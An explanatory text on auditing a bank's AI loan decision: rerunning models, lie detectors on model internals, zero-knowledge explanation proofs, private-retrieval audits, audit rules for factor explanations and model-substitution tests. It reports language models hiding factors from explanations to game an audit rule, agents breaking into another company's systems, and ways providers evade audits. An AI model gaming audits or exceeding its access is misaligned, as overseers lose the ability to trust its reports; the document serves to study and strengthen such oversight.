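An auditor with the bank's model, the applicant's file and her letter can find out whether the model refused her. If the bank won't hand over the model, cryptography and statistical tests can replace some of the access the auditor would have had.

### Rerunning the model

With full access, the check takes four steps:

1. Load the version of the model that the bank used on the day of the refusal, and the applicant's record as it stood then.
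2. Run the model and compare its output with the letter. The model gives 720, an approval, so the refusal is an altered decision.
3. Run the trusted explanation method for the reported decision. For a refusal it returns existing debts, so the reason in the letter matches the reference explanation.
4. Search the bank's records for whatever changed the decision after the model ran.

An auditor who did only the third step would approve the employee's letter. The fourth step is necessary because testing the model cannot reveal the employee's dislike.

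LIME samples at random, so without the bank's settings and random seed, the auditor could mistake random variation between two runs for tampering. Language models are harder to check. If the auditor reruns one and finds a 40 percent chance of refusal, the refusal in the letter could have come from either the software or an employee, and only a log of the original run can show which. A recomputed chance of 0.1 percent would be a much stronger reason to suspect that an employee changed the decision.

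### How much access auditors get

Auditors often have less to work with. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

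How much deeper access helps depends on the question. Internal values helped Goyal and colleagues detect swapped responses, but when they estimated the gap between two groups' average outcomes, deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's own model was large enough to use them.

They also trained detectors to recognise when four language models were following instructions to lie about simple facts. Detectors trained on 3,000 conversations without the models' internal values had an average AUROC (the chance of rating a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply) of 0.90. Adding values from one internal layer raised the average to 0.98, and detectors with that layer but only 100 conversations reached 0.92. But detectors with the most data and access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on. An auditor who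 can read a model's internal values therefore still needs a record of what the model decided.

### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

A bank may refuse access to its model because the model is a trade secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets the bank keep the model secret and still prove that it computed an explanation correctly. The system uses two cryptographic tools. A *commitment* is a short string computed from secret data that reveals nothing about the data but matches no other data. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a computation on secret data was correct without revealing the data.

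The procedure is as follows:

1. Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights. The model's general design is public.
2. The applicant submits her record and a random number. The bank has already committed to a random number of its own, and the sum of the two determines which similar records LIME will use.
3. The bank runs the model on her record and on 300 similar ones. It then fits LIME's simple linear model to the results and keeps the five features with the largest weights.
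4. The bank sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof.
5. Her software checks the proof against the published commitment.

The shared random number prevents the bank from running LIME repeatedly and choosing the result it likes best. Martens and colleagues' finding about SHAP suggests the bank could otherwise do this.

Proving every step of the fitting would be slow, so the bank proves only that its linear model is close to the best possible one. A companion calculation gives a lower bound on the penalty for errors. If the bank's model has a penalty of 10.02 and the lower bound is 10.00, the model's penalty is within 0.02 of the lowest possible, however the bank found the model.

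Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three public datasets about income and credit. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units, which makes roughly 700 weights at most, and their random forests had five or six trees. The table gives the costs for the neural networks, using the variant of LIME that they recommend:

| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
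| Time to check the proof | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The slowest variant of standard LIME took about 1.5 minutes. At 1.17 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 applicants would take the researchers' 64-processor server about 20 hours, which would probably be practical for a mortgage lender. The proof software requires weights rounded to four decimal places, and this rounding reduced the networks' accuracy by about one percentage point.

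Yadav and colleagues measured fidelity by taking 1,000 records close to each applicant's and counting how often the linear explanation and the model gave the same decision. The variants of standard LIME differed little, though sampling from a bell curve worked slightly better than uniform sampling on the dataset with the most features.

This measure can give an uninformative explanation a high score. If the model approves everyone similar to the applicant, a linear model that also approves them all gets a perfect score without identifying anything that matters. BorderLIME avoids this by moving away from her record in several random directions until the decision changes, then explaining the model at the nearest point where it changed. Its fidelity matched or exceeded standard LIME's. But it describes the model near a borderline record, which may be quite different from her own.

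### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly, but not that LIME found the real basis for the model's output. Rudin's objection that a surrogate can match a model for the wrong reasons still applies when the surrogate comes with a proof. Yadav and colleagues accept this and describe verifiability as one of several conditions for trustworthy explanations, alongside faithfulness and resistance to attack.

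A bank could also train its model so that LIME returns innocent-looking reasons for biased decisions. Preventing that requires a proof of how the bank trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The model's owner proves that running the standard training algorithm on a particular dataset produces the committed model. This would rule out a secret change to the algorithm that favors innocent-looking explanations, but the dataset could still be biased.

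The proof also does not establish that the committed model decides anyone's application. A bank could run that model only to produce decisions and explanations for the proofs, while another model or an employee makes the actual decisions. In our case, a valid proof would show an approval, and the applicant would notice that it contradicts the refusal in her letter, so the employee would have to leave the proof out. The system would therefore expose him only if the bank had to attach a proof to every refusal. The bank would also have to publish one commitment for all its customers, since otherwise it could commit to a different model for each of them.

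Proofs for large language models require far more computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, about a billion times as many as the networks in ExpProof. The method reduces the computation partly through a shortcut for multiplying tables of numbers. Multiplying a 100 × 1,000 table by a 1,000 × 1,000 table takes 100 million multiplications, but the work of proving the result grows only with the number of entries in the two tables, which is 1.1 million in this case. The size of the proof and the time to check it also stay constant as the model grows.

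Those last two figures measure the burden on the recipient, while the provider's main cost is creating the proof. *Beyond Training* (2026), an assessment of tools for AI governance, puts that cost orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable for the largest models, and reports that none of four vendors offered such proofs. LIME would add to the cost because it needs hundreds of model runs for each explanation. Even a cheap proof would show only that a particular model produced a particular text, and the reasons in that text could still be a rationalisation.

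### Hiding which answers the auditor will use

A provider that knows which queries matter can hide a small bias by falsifying only a few answers. Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol called R²esPIR to keep the provider from knowing which answers will count:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of records, for example 2,000.
2. The provider's model decides every case, and the provider commits to the full table of answers.
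3. The auditor picks 400 records at random and retrieves their answers through *private information retrieval*, which hides the choice from the provider.

To retrieve an answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a one at the wanted position and zeros elsewhere. The provider multiplies its table by this list, which it cannot read. The zeros cancel every other answer, and the auditor decrypts the one that remains. One lookup took about a millisecond for a small table and 3.6 seconds for an 8-gigabyte table.

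The protocol assumes that a regulator can force the provider to take part and that the agreed records represent its real users. To catch false answers, the auditor also needs canaries, records for which it already knows the right answer. Godinot and colleagues calculated what would happen if a provider tried to hide half of its bias, with 20 canaries that it fails to recognise 80 percent of the time:

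| Data and groups | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, R²esPIR | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, R²esPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), by race | 39 | 156 | 36.5% | 60.1% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The protocol roughly doubles the chance of detection in most settings, but much of this gain comes from an assumption about the provider. A canary's chance of exposing a false answer depends on the share of answers that are false. The agreed set was twice as large as the audited one, so hiding the same bias would require twice as many false answers, leaving their share unchanged. The share doubled because Godinot and colleagues assumed that the provider would remove all of its bias, rather than half, to guard against an unlucky sample.

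Their theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for the provider to pass with a chosen probability, but it doesn't show that fewer would fail. In all seven settings they tested, the theorem's safety margin is larger than the permitted bias, so they used the number of changes that would remove the bias completely. A normal approximation gives a much smaller margin. In the COMPAS example, about 94 changes would give the provider an 80 percent chance of passing, and 20 canaries would catch the provider about 42 percent of the time, only slightly more often than in an ordinary audit.

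The protocol also can't detect a provider that lies consistently. The bank has a copy of our applicant's letter, so it could enter a refusal for her in the table, and the employee's decision would pass the audit as the model's. Godinot and colleagues suggest that a stronger design would run the committed model directly on encrypted records, but this usually requires changes to the model and far more computing.

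### Checking factors that the model left out

Even auditors who can run a model lack the resources to test every factor in every decision. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that how auditors choose which factors to test can reward explanations that omit factors.

In one set-up, a language model makes a decision and rates each factor's importance from 0 to 1. The auditor replaces a factor several times and records how often the decision changes. The model's penalty is the square of the difference between its rating and that frequency. An auditor who can run only a few tests might concentrate on the factors the model rated most important.

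Suppose that replacing an applicant's debts would change the decision half the time, and the model honestly rates them at 0.5. With three replacements, the auditor can only measure 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so the honest rating always incurs a penalty, averaging 0.083. If the model instead rates debts at 0, the auditor never tests them and the penalty is zero, so the model scores better by hiding them.

The remedy is to reserve some tests for factors chosen without regard to the ratings. A model that hides its reliance on debts then risks an average penalty of 0.333 whenever the auditor tests them. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy for a simulated agent that only wants to minimise its penalty:

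| How the auditor chooses factors | Factors rated truthfully |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 63.1% |
| 10% of tests regardless of the ratings, the rest in proportion | About 98% |
| All tests regardless of the ratings | 100% |

Paying the agent a bonus for each factor it reported made it exaggerate instead, rating factors with no influence at about 0.39.

Reserving 10 percent won't always be enough. If every factor changes the decision half the time and each test uses three replacements, honesty does better than hiding everything only when the reserved share exceeds 0.083/0.333, or 25 percent. With 20 replacements per test, the threshold falls to about 5 percent. The simulated agent probably did well with 10 percent because many of its factors had either a clear effect or none, and such factors produce little random error.

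Zhang and colleagues also tested five commercial language models. When shown the expected reward for each strategy, the models almost always hid factors under the first rule and reported truthfully under the last. They adapted much less when given only a description of the rule. Current models may therefore not infer this incentive from the rule alone, though a bank's lawyers could.

Because the auditor replaces one factor at a time, the method can miss factors that change the decision only when replaced together. If either high debts or low income is enough for a refusal, changing one of them makes no difference for an applicant who has both.

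### Testing which model answered

All these checks could examine the wrong model if a bank rents its model from a provider that secretly uses a cheaper one. An auditor who can run the advertised model can compare its answers with the provider's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this by ranking each of the provider's answers among answers from the auditor's own copy of the advertised model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The test queries look like ordinary requests, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise the test and switch to the advertised model.

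Honest providers also use different settings, which can make the right model look like a substitute. *API-TAIL* deals with this by calculating how surprising the advertised model would find each answer:

z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An answer's surprise is the sum of the negative log probabilities of its tokens. An answer with a surprise of 38, where the expected value is 20 and the standard deviation is 5, has a z-score of 3.6. Settings such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are, tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores average close to zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one set-up, more than seven such answers out of 200 indicated a substitute.

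API-TAIL's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent on 26 honest services. When a substitute wrote 10 percent of the answers, API-TAIL detected it with 200 requests at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Zhu and colleagues' test, recalibrated to tolerate the same range of honest settings, detected none of the substitutes in the main comparison. One API-TAIL audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

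The failures matter for the bank, though. When answers were long, API-TAIL almost never detected one deployment of the advertised model's previous release, even when that deployment produced a quarter of them. Copies of the advertised model at very low numerical precision passed almost every test with short answers. By contrast, a service that openly added its own instructions to each request failed 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones.

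Neither test works if the advertised model's weights are secret. Auditors can then compare the style of the answers they receive with the *fingerprints* of known models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* for unofficial resellers of models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Of 24 model connections sold by three resellers, 11 failed the fingerprint test and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through all three resellers.

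A fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and a reseller that passes could later switch models. These resellers were also a small, unofficial part of the market, so their failure rate is weak evidence about established providers. Even a reliable test evaluates a batch of answers together, so it could show that a provider used a substitute for some applicants but not whether our applicant was one of them.

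### The methods compared

Three of the four combinations of decision and explanation involve a falsehood. The table shows which of them each method can expose if the auditor also has the applicant's letter:

| Method | Access needed | What it can expose | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the model | Model, original record and settings | All three false combinations | Staff time and a few model runs | The bank may supply a different model or record |
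| ExpProof | Published commitment and a proof for each decision | A false explanation with either decision, and an altered decision with a supporting explanation if the letter contradicts the proof | 1–5 minutes per proof for very small networks | LIME may be unfaithful, and staff can act outside the proof |
| R²esPIR | The provider's answers for a large agreed set, plus canaries | Altered decisions, whatever the explanation, if the provider's answer contradicts a canary | A model run for every agreed record | Consistent lies, and all false explanations |
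| Tests regardless of reported importance | Repeated runs of the model with changed inputs | A false explanation of the model's own decision, and an altered decision when the first run contradicts the letter | Several runs per factor | Factors that matter only in combination |
| Model-substitution tests | A batch of answers, and usually the advertised model's weights | Altered decisions that come from a substitute model, but only across a batch | Under $0.16 and 2–8 processor minutes for API-TAIL | Similar models, individual letters and the truth of the reasons |
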